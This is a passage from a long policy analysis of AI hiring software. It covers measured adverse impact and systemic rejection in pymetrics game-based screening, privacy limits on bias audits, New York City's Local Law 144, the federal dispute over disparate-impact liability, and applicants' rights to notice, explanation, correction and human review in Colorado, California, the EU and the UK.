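Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants were popular, so 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Fewer than a quarter of the 82 positions account for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so a vendor that checked each position could fix most of the problem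 by rebuilding a few models.

Testing hundreds of positions risks false alarms. Even if the software treated everyone alike, a test with a 5% error rate would find a significant gap at about 39 of 772 positions. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions it identifies, or about four of the 82. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have failed.

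These gaps appeared even though game results contain no names, schools or dates, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The study doesn't establish why the effort fell short. Perhaps the people the company used to check a model differed from those who later applied.

Hiring without pymetrics also involves discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large US companies. According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary, the study found that 7% of positions discriminated against distinctively Black names. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether the games discriminated more or less than recruiters.

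### Rejected everywhere

Systemic rejection is the rejection of one applicant from every position she applies to. Some of it is bound to happen by bad luck. If three employers decide independently and reject 40%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the chance that one person fails at all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8%. In general, for *k* positions with selection rates *s*₁ to *sₖ*, the baseline is

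(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *sₖ*).

Bommasani and colleagues compared this baseline with real applicants' outcomes. Of those who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. Independent decisions would have produced about 3% if every position had rejected the average 41.8%, though the researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rate. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, again more than the baseline. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

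An applicant's results at different employers were not independent because the software reused her game play. If two models gave similar weight to processing speed, for example, a slow player would do badly with both. But applicants also differ in ability, and many employers would reject someone with weak qualifications even if each had its own recruiter.

The researchers tried to address this by applying their baseline to Kline, Rose and Walters' fictitious applicants, where it predicted the rate of systemic rejection well. They suggest that the extra rejections may be distinctive to hiring through a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave different employers less reason to reject the same ones. A better comparison would follow real applicants through several employers that don't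 share a vendor, but the researchers had no such data.

Software can be tested in a way that recruiters can't, because a model gives the same answer every time. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got results for 939. Even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52 models. So the applicants whom the software rejected everywhere they applied would still have received recommendations for other jobs.

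Few people would apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They let each person apply only to models that had assessed other applicants to the same jobs, about 145 models on average. An applicant would have to apply to 25 of these to bring her risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. A model's recommendation would only get her considered by a recruiter. Such a search would also be hard to plan because job advertisements seldom name the vendor.

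84% of the people in the data applied to only one pymetrics position, so few of them faced this problem during the study. The problem would matter more if a larger share of employers used the same vendor. Discrimination law offers little help to someone who is rejected everywhere for a trait it doesn't protect, such as slow reactions in a game.

The researchers also had no information about anyone's later job performance, so they could not test whether the scores predicted it. The repeated rejections could therefore reflect real differences between applicants or the same scoring mistake repeated across employers. The results cover only one vendor's games up to 2022 and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

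### Collecting sensitive data to check for bias

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, either because they had not answered or because the employer had not let pymetrics ask. The researchers could calculate an impact ratio for Black applicants at only 772 of the 1,746 positions, partly because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They think this makes them undercount the harm, and they probably do undercount the people affected. But the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race do better or worse than those who don't.

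Privacy law gives employers reasons not to ask applicants for the sensitive data needed to measure discrimination. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data, including data on ethnicity and health, unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but applicants can rarely give it freely to an employer. A voluntary question about ethnicity comes closer to valid consent than a scored test does, as long as applicants can skip it without any disadvantage. They may still worry that the person making the hiring decision will see their answer.

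US law makes disability harder to measure than race. Employers generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, with exceptions such as voluntary surveys for affirmative action. Even with complete data, a single impact ratio for all disabled applicants would be of little use, because a timed game creates different barriers for a blind applicant than for one with depression.

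Self-reported data on race is the most accurate, but many people don't report their race. Guessing it from their names fills the gaps, although the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

Wrong guesses about race can hide adverse impact. Suppose software recommends 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, so the true ratio is 0.67. If only 60% of the people the method labels Black are Black and the rest are white, the software will seem to recommend 48% of Black applicants. If 90% of the people it labels white are white and the rest are Black, the software will seem to recommend 58% of white applicants. The measured ratio is then 0.83, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

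Some methods estimate an applicant's race by combining her surname with the racial makeup of her neighborhood. This is more accurate than using the surname alone, but it requires her address. An auditor can limit the intrusion by using probabilities for the whole group and not saving a racial label for any one person.

EU law on checking for bias has become more permissive. As passed in 2024, the AI Act let vendors of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, were not enough. They have to restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In 2026 the EU extended this legal basis to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems. An employer can therefore check a tool itself instead of relying on the vendor's assurance, which matters because the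 same software can pass a bias check at one employer and fail at another. Applicants still don't have to supply the data, so the wider legal basis works best together with voluntary questions.

The pymetrics study shows one way to reduce the risk. The company gave the researchers coded IDs instead of names. The researchers' contract required them to encrypt the data, keep a log of who used it, and delete everything within 24 hours of the agreement's end. But other researchers can't check the analysis without getting the data from the company again.

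### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of hiring software. Employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool, or risk civil penalties.

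The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law doesn't require the employer to stop using a tool with a ratio below 0.8. Instead, it relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to act on the published ratios.

An auditor may use data that a vendor has gathered from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's example calculation appears to merge these data into one set. Auditing the pymetrics data this way would have produced a passing 0.90 for Black applicants and left out the 82 positions with adverse impact. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately. Each group might then contain few applicants, which would make the results less certain and could reveal how one person did.

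Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These low numbers do not prove that the others broke the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posts nothing may use no software, may believe that its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Employers with bad results also have more reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published ratios are probably better than those of the typical tool.

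The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the department had found one. Some of the 17 may not be actual violations, but such a wide gap suggests that the department's checks were not working.

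According to the comptroller's statement, reproduced in 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will rarely hear about employers that disclose nothing.

The audit made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. In January 2026, DLA Piper's lawyers advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Later legislation has so far added research, with New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordering a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt can avoid disclosing anything unless the department asks for its records.

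### The dispute over adverse-impact liability

An impact ratio below 0.8 has mattered to US employers because they can be liable for disparate impact even if they did not intend to discriminate. The main federal law on such liability is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited a power company from requiring a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers.

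Congress wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

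President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further. Its opinion for the EEOC, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

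Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city discarded the results to avoid a disparate-impact lawsuit, which meant denying promotions because of race. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so most employers face the same pressure.

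Under its reading of Title VII, unequal effects count only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Courts should presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs must also produce specific evidence that the practice itself caused the unequal effects and that an equally effective alternative exists.

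This would make most lawsuits over hiring software very hard to win. Software that learns from an employer's current staff can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and *Mobley v. Workday* depends on disparate-impact claims. Plaintiffs would also have trouble proving that a fairer model was available, because the vendor holds the data needed to build one. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who had years of pymetrics records, could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

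The opinion's reasoning could also affect vendors that try to reduce bias. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. HireVue and pymetrics have adjusted their models to narrow the gaps between groups, and a white applicant could argue that she lost a recommendation because of such an adjustment. Vendors could answer that they chose a fairer rule before anyone applied and used it for everyone, whereas New Haven threw out the results of people who had already passed.

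The opinion is less convincing when it interprets the statute. "Convenient" is a much lower standard than "business necessity", and the 1991 law expressly places the burden of proof on the employer. The office argues that its narrow reading keeps the law constitutional, but this will persuade only judges who share its view of the Constitution. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employees and applicants can still sue, but that employers are likely to use its arguments in court.

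In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued guidance defending disparate-impact liability. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office) describes disparate-impact liability as a longstanding and constitutional tool, and says that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. It also lists data collection among the ways organizations can keep their practices fair. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the guidance as a reminder that people keep their rights under both state and federal law.

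Both sides accept that unequal results can help expose hidden intent. They disagree about whether an unjustified barrier is wrong when nobody intended it. The states' view fits software better, because a model has no motives to expose and the people who built it may not know that it disadvantages anyone. The federal government's strongest point is that liability based on unequal results can tempt employers to adjust those results. The business-necessity defense reduces that temptation by letting employers keep a valid test despite unequal results, but proving validity costs money, and some employers would rather adjust the outcome.

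Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion complicates employers' decisions about testing for unintentional bias. An employer in New York City may have to publish its impact ratios every year, while the federal government regards acting on them as suspect. An employer that stops measuring avoids creating evidence against itself, but it will have no analysis of its own to respond with if a plaintiff obtains the data and calculates the ratios.

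On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains. National Law Review had reported that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027 and that it would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines. Courts and auditors can still calculate impact ratios, since the calculation does not depend on the rule.

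On the same day, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year by job category. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports the argument of the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, that companies have used the figures to favor some groups in hiring and promotion, and that the EEOC can still subpoena data for an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Investigators had used the reports to decide where to look, and a subpoena helps only after they have chosen a target.

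Ending the reports does little for privacy, because they contain totals for each group and no names. They also cover only people whom a company has hired, so they could not have revealed the adverse impact in the pymetrics data. Researchers could find it only because a vendor was willing to share its records. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

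## Rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review

Impact ratios describe groups, so an employer with perfect ratios may still have rejected an applicant because its software misread her résumé. She needs individual rights to find that out. European data protection law has given people such rights since 2018. US states have passed narrower versions, and the rules in Colorado and California take effect on January 1, 2027.

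### How much the software has to matter

Most of these rights apply only when software has played a large enough part in a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or a similarly serious effect on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. An employer can try to avoid Article 22 by saying that a recruiter always makes the decision.

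In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. Without this rule, the Court reasoned, the bureau could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

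The same reasoning would seem to cover a match score if recruiters hardly ever contact anyone who scores below a certain level, although the Court was not ruling on hiring. Unlike SCHUFA, which scored people on its own account, a hiring vendor often works on the employer's instructions, and then the applicant has to send her request to the employer.

In the UK, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the looser rules mentioned earlier, which allow most automated decisions if the employer provides safeguards. The safeguards apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement". EU court rulings made since Brexit don't bind British judges, so an applicant in the UK can cite *SCHUFA*, but the judge doesn't have to follow it.

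California's privacy rules cover a system if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

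Colorado's threshold is lower, and it has no minimum size. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software if its output affects the outcome of a decision about a job, a place in education or another important opportunity, and is more than a minor factor in that decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objects that this is a much lower bar than California's. The difference matters when a recruiter carefully reads only the top 100 résumés in a ranked list of 2,000. In California, the employer could say that a person made the decisions about those 100, but could hardly say so about the 1,900 that nobody opened. Under Colorado's test, the ranking affected the outcome for all 2,000 applicants.

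An applicant can't see how a recruiter used a score, so Colorado's October 6 draft rules presume that the software influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information (as described in Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

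Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, replies that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software independently. In July, the Chamber (2026) had argued that a reviewer who often agrees with the software should not trigger the law if she has the practical ability to override it. Agreement does prove little, but only the employer has records of what the recruiter did, so it makes sense for the employer to produce them. The employer would have good evidence if the recruiter wrote down her own rating before seeing the software's score.

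### What Colorado dropped

Colorado passed the first broad US law on these systems in 2024. It would have required vendors, employers and schools to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Organizations that used the software would also have needed a risk management program and a yearly impact assessment.

None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, which removed all three duties (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The legislature had already convened several task forces on the subject (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*). In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the 2024 act as excessive and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. In April 2026 a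 large AI developer sued, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the new law's sponsor, said that "our laws must keep up to ensure transparency and protections against discrimination" (quoted in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The law does a good deal for transparency, but on discrimination it mainly confirms that existing state law applies to vendors and employers, each according to its share of the fault. It also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor can't use its contract to shift its share of the cost to the employer.

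The new law is broader than the old one in one respect. Marmor and colleagues point out that software no longer has to infer anything to be covered, so a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify. Colorado's law could therefore cover the "kill questions" that the ICO does not count as decisions in the UK. Crenshaw asks the state to exclude them.

### Notice

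When an employer collects applicants' data, the GDPR requires it to tell them that it makes automated decisions, roughly how the software works, and what the consequences may be. In Colorado, a link to a public notice near the application form is enough. California requires more before the software runs. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the business must describe what kinds of information affect the output, what role a person plays, and what alternative exists for people who opt out.

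An Illinois law has required employers since January 2026 to notify applicants when they use AI in recruitment or hiring. The law also makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An older Illinois law covers AI analysis of video interviews. Employers must explain beforehand how the AI works and which general characteristics it assesses, get the applicant's consent, and delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks.

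A notice helps an applicant only if she can act on it. Someone who learns that the software may transcribe a deaf accent inaccurately can ask for a different kind of interview. But most people who read "we may use automated tools" will apply anyway because they want the job. Some employers may post no notice at all, as in New York City.

### Explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an applicant can ask an employer for a copy of her personal data and for the source of any data she did not supply. For automated decisions, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The employer has a month to answer and can take two more months for complex requests.

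In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what "meaningful information" means, which lawyers had disputed for years. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

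The company had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that does so must submit the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right of access. National law can't automatically exclude such information from that right.

Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, a Colorado employer must send her, without being asked, a plain-language description of the decision and the role software played in it. The employer must also tell her how to find out the software's name, its vendor, and the types and sources of data it used. The statute doesn't explicitly require reasons. The first draft of the state's rules, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the letter to give the principal reasons, and it treats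 a reference to the employer's "internal standards" as too vague. The letter would also have to include the applicant's score if that was a main reason, and any factor that led to an automatic rejection.

The August draft also covers inferences. In one of its examples, software rejects an applicant because it has inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and location, and the employer's letter must state this. This is close to Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences, except that the employer does not have to justify the inference. An applicant who received such a letter would at least have grounds for a discrimination complaint. Employers will presumably stop using software that produces such damaging reasons, or the stated reasons will become blander.

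The draft rules require an employer to be able to explain how the software influenced its decision. This could be difficult with tools such as the interview scorer described earlier, which converts an answer into a long list of numbers and weights them. The employer can tell an applicant that she scored low on teamwork, but it may not be able to tell her what in her answer produced the score.

California gives people a right to the specific output, how the software produced it, and how the business used it.

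### Correction

The GDPR's right to correct errors, like the right to dispute a consumer report, helps more with facts than with scores. Colorado's law expressly exempts "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from its correction requirement.

The August draft makes this limit less serious. If an applicant corrects her data and asks for reconsideration, the employer must run the decision again with the corrected data, so a wrong score can change even though she can't dispute it directly. If the data came from someone else and the employer has no documents to support them, her own statement is enough to establish that they are wrong. The employer must also put the rejection on hold "where possible" while it makes the correction, though this helps little if it has already filled the job.

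Errors that come from outside sources are harder to trace. The October draft requires employers to name each source of data, such as a particular data broker or social media company. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires less, since listing "categories" of data would be pointless if every source had to appear by name. But the statute lists "sources" separately from "categories", so the Department's reading is at least as natural. Applicants also need the broker's name, because until the broker corrects its file, it can sell the same error to other employers.

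Crenshaw's practical objection is stronger. Under the October draft, an employer that doesn't hold the relevant data has 15 days to list every third party that does and explain how to contact each one. A small company that rents its hiring software may not know who supplied its vendor's supplier. Crenshaw proposes giving employers 45 days and requiring them to identify only the company that gave them the data.

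### Human review

When the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has the right to obtain "human intervention", give their point of view and contest the decision. The UK kept these rights when it loosened its other rules on automated decisions, and it extended the rights to the decisions it newly allowed.

SB 26-189 gives a rejected applicant the opportunity for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". It defines the review in more detail than European law does. The reviewer must be trained, understand the software's limits, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The August draft adds that the reviewer should, if feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer may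 not use automated decision-making software in the review and must give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence. The employer must answer within 45 days.

How much human review an applicant gets depends on what counts as "commercially reasonable". The factors in the August draft include the harm to the person, the employer's size and the cost of the review. The employer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft rules presume that review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies a "basic human need". The draft gives housing as its example, and losing one job opportunity among many would probably not qualify.

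A review can also be shallow and still comply. In another example in the draft, a store's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at any other evidence. An employer could treat an applicant with a low match score the same way. This kind of review would catch a malfunction but not an unreasonable threshold.

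California requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal them to a person who can overturn the result. However, a business doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software solely to assess ability for a hiring or admission decision, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Vendors of screening software generally say that theirs does this. Many applicants in California will therefore be able to learn about a score but not appeal it.

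### Students

The US student records law, FERPA, lets a student or a young student's parents inspect her records within 45 days of a request, ask the school to amend anything inaccurate or misleading, and get a hearing if it refuses. If she loses, she can add a statement to the file. She can use this process to remove a false record that she missed 30 days of school, but not to contest a teacher's judgment that her essay deserved a C.

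Colorado's law lets schools that are subject to FERPA rely on their existing procedures for notices, corrections and appeals. The law clearly covers decisions such as admission and scholarships, but it may not cover a zero on one essay, because it excludes routine academic administration that doesn't influence an important decision. A university might also argue that exam proctoring falls under the exclusion for fraud prevention, though that exclusion seems aimed at controls that other laws require. California's rules matter even less to most students, because they apply to businesses, and most universities are public or nonprofit.

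Under Article 15 of the GDPR, European students can request the recording of their exam and any flags attached to it. As in hiring, an instructor who reports a student after only glancing at a suspicion level has arguably "drawn strongly" on it. UK law lets a university withhold a copy of a student's exam answers, but not the student's marks or the examiner's comments.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

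The GDPR gives rights to the person whose data a company uses, while the AI Act mostly puts duties on vendors and the organizations that use their systems. The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates, decides on admissions, grades students or monitors exams for cheating.

Vendors of such systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers and schools must assign oversight to competent staff, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants or students that they are using it. People also have a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions that a recruiter or other person made with the software's help.

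These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that year to December 2, 2027, largely because the technical standards that vendors need were not ready. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so applicants will probably have trouble using it before then. The ban on inferring emotions already applies. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could more easily justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

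### The same rejection in Denver, Berlin and London

Suppose a retailer uses the same software in all three cities. The software scores applicants out of 100, and the retailer automatically rejects everyone below 70. On January 12, 2027, three applicants with identical résumés each score 64. The software adds three points for every year of relevant experience, but it counted two years instead of five because it missed a job listed in a side column. If it had counted all five, each applicant would have scored 73.

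The applicant in Denver should hear from the retailer by February 11. The letter has to describe the software's role and explain how to request her data. If the final rules keep the August draft's requirements, it will also give her score, the threshold and the main reason, too little experience. She will probably notice at once that a job is missing, and she can then have it added and ask for the decision to be run again.

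The applicant in Berlin gets no such letter. The retailer should have told her about the automated decision when she applied, but she has to ask to learn more. If she sends a request on the day of the rejection, the retailer has until February 12 to reply. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it might tell her that she would have passed with five years of experience, and she would then know what to correct. If she suspects discrimination, the answer may come too late, because German law gives a rejected applicant only two months to claim compensation from the employer, and the retailer could take up to three months to answer a complex request.

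She may also be able to argue that the automatic rejection was itself illegal. European regulators have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. A retailer with 300 applicants would find it hard to argue that it needed software to do this.

In London the retailer can automate the rejection without showing that automation was necessary. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and have a person step in if she asks, but the Act sets no deadline for telling her. She can make the same request for her data as the applicant in Berlin. If the answer is vague, she can complain to the retailer and then to the ICO. Since June 2026 the retailer has had to acknowledge such complaints within 30 days.

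| | Denver | Berlin | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told without asking | The software's role, within 30 days; score and reasons under the August draft | General notice when applying | That software made the decision |
| Can find out by asking | Data used, their sources, the tool and its vendor | Data used, their source, the score and how the software reached it | Much the same as Berlin, with less certainty about how full the explanation must be |
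| Can correct the missing job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can get a human review | If commercially reasonable | Yes | Yes |
| Can sue over a breach of these rights | No | Yes | Yes |

The applicant in Denver is the most likely to discover the mistake, because she doesn't have to suspect anything first. But if the retailer never sends the letter, only the state attorney general can act. The applicants in Europe can sue the retailer themselves, although few will do so over a job they might not have got anyway. If the retailer has hired someone by the time it corrects the record, none of the three gets the job.

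### Whether human review works

All of these laws assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. In a University of Washington experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people followed racially biased AI advice up to 90% of the time, which casts doubt on that assumption. If nine of every ten places went to one of two equally large groups, the impact ratio would be about 0.11, far below the four-fifths threshold.

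Under certain conditions, some participants followed the software's advice even when they considered it poor or unimportant. The résumés were similar in quality, so participants had little reason to argue with the advice. A recruiter might object if the software ranked an obviously weaker candidate first. Participants who took a test of their own unconscious associations before screening were 13% more likely to choose candidates who ran against racial stereotypes.

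*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) tested how people identified candidates' occupations from short biographies, with or without help from three different models. Accurate models made people more accurate, but some models reduced the bias in people's choices while others increased it. An employer therefore can't learn how its recruiters will behave by testing the software alone.

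The best evidence that review can work comes from outside hiring and education. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding the software's recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They did this work every day and had other information, including the call itself and the family's records. A recruiter who sees only a name and a match score has no comparable information for judging whether the score is wrong.

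Checks on contested results also find errors, as the rescoring of Dallas students' tests showed. The reviewer reads the work itself, knowing that someone disputes the result. This is closer to the review Colorado's rules describe than to a recruiter's routine approval of a ranked list.

Reviewers should also not ask a chatbot for a second opinion. *BiasLab* (2026) tested which side language models take on workplace questions and found that they uniformly favored using AI in hiring. The August draft's ban on automated help in the review therefore seems sensible, even if it slows reviews.

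Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green argues that the policies also help agencies avoid responsibility for flawed software by shifting blame to human reviewers. Green suggests that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and show that the proposed oversight works.

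### Cost, trade secrets and the missing duty of care

Employers object first to the cost of human review. The law firm Littler, which represents employers, argues that a hiring tool may not be worth buying if the employer must also set up a parallel human process, and that an employer might therefore reasonably call the review commercially unreasonable. The cost depends heavily on how many applicants request a review. Suppose an employer rejects 980 of 1,000 applicants and each review takes half an hour. If 5% of them request one, the employer spends about 25 hours on 49 reviews. If all of them do, it spends 490 hours, and the software saves it very little time.

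Few people are likely to ask for human review. But if a tool pays for itself only when nobody checks its rejections, as Littler's argument implies, part of the saving comes from leaving its mistakes uncorrected. Small employers have a stronger objection because Colorado's law has no exemption based on size, though the factors in the August draft include an employer's capacity.

Employers also have little time to prepare. The Colorado attorney general's office must adopt its rules before January 1, 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, and it accepted comments until the hearing on October 26. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time to comply at that hearing. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional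 violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wants a binding delay of at least twelve months, because such a promise does not limit later enforcement.

Under the October draft, an applicant who asks for her data gets her final score. Crenshaw objects on trade secret grounds, warning that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. One person's score reveals almost nothing about a model, though thousands of scores matched with résumés could reveal quite a lot. Applicants might learn, for example, that adding a certain skill is worth five points. But if applicants can raise their scores by adding a word, the score is a poor measure of ability, and secrecy hides that flaw without fixing it. For real trade secrets, the EU court's solution of showing them to a judge or regulator seems better than Crenshaw's, which would give the applicant the categories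 of data behind her score but not the score.

Advocates think Colorado's proposed rules are too weak. In joint comments, the Consumer Federation of America, Fairplay and EPIC, the privacy group that complained about HireVue, called the rules a positive step but pointed to provisions that companies could use to evade responsibility. In July, before the first draft of the rules, EPIC and its partners had asked the state to close loopholes in the statute itself.

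The larger gap is the lack of a duty of care, which Colorado dropped. A letter can show one applicant that the software missed a job, but it can't reveal a pattern of discrimination like the one researchers found in the pymetrics data. The 2024 act's yearly assessments would have made employers look for such patterns whether or not anyone complained. Supporters of the new law can answer that discrimination remains illegal and that the assessments might have become paperwork, as many of New York City's audits may have. Still, an applicant who suspects discrimination now has to sue under state law with only her own letter as evidence. A state can require notice and ban discriminatory effects in the same law, as Illinois does.

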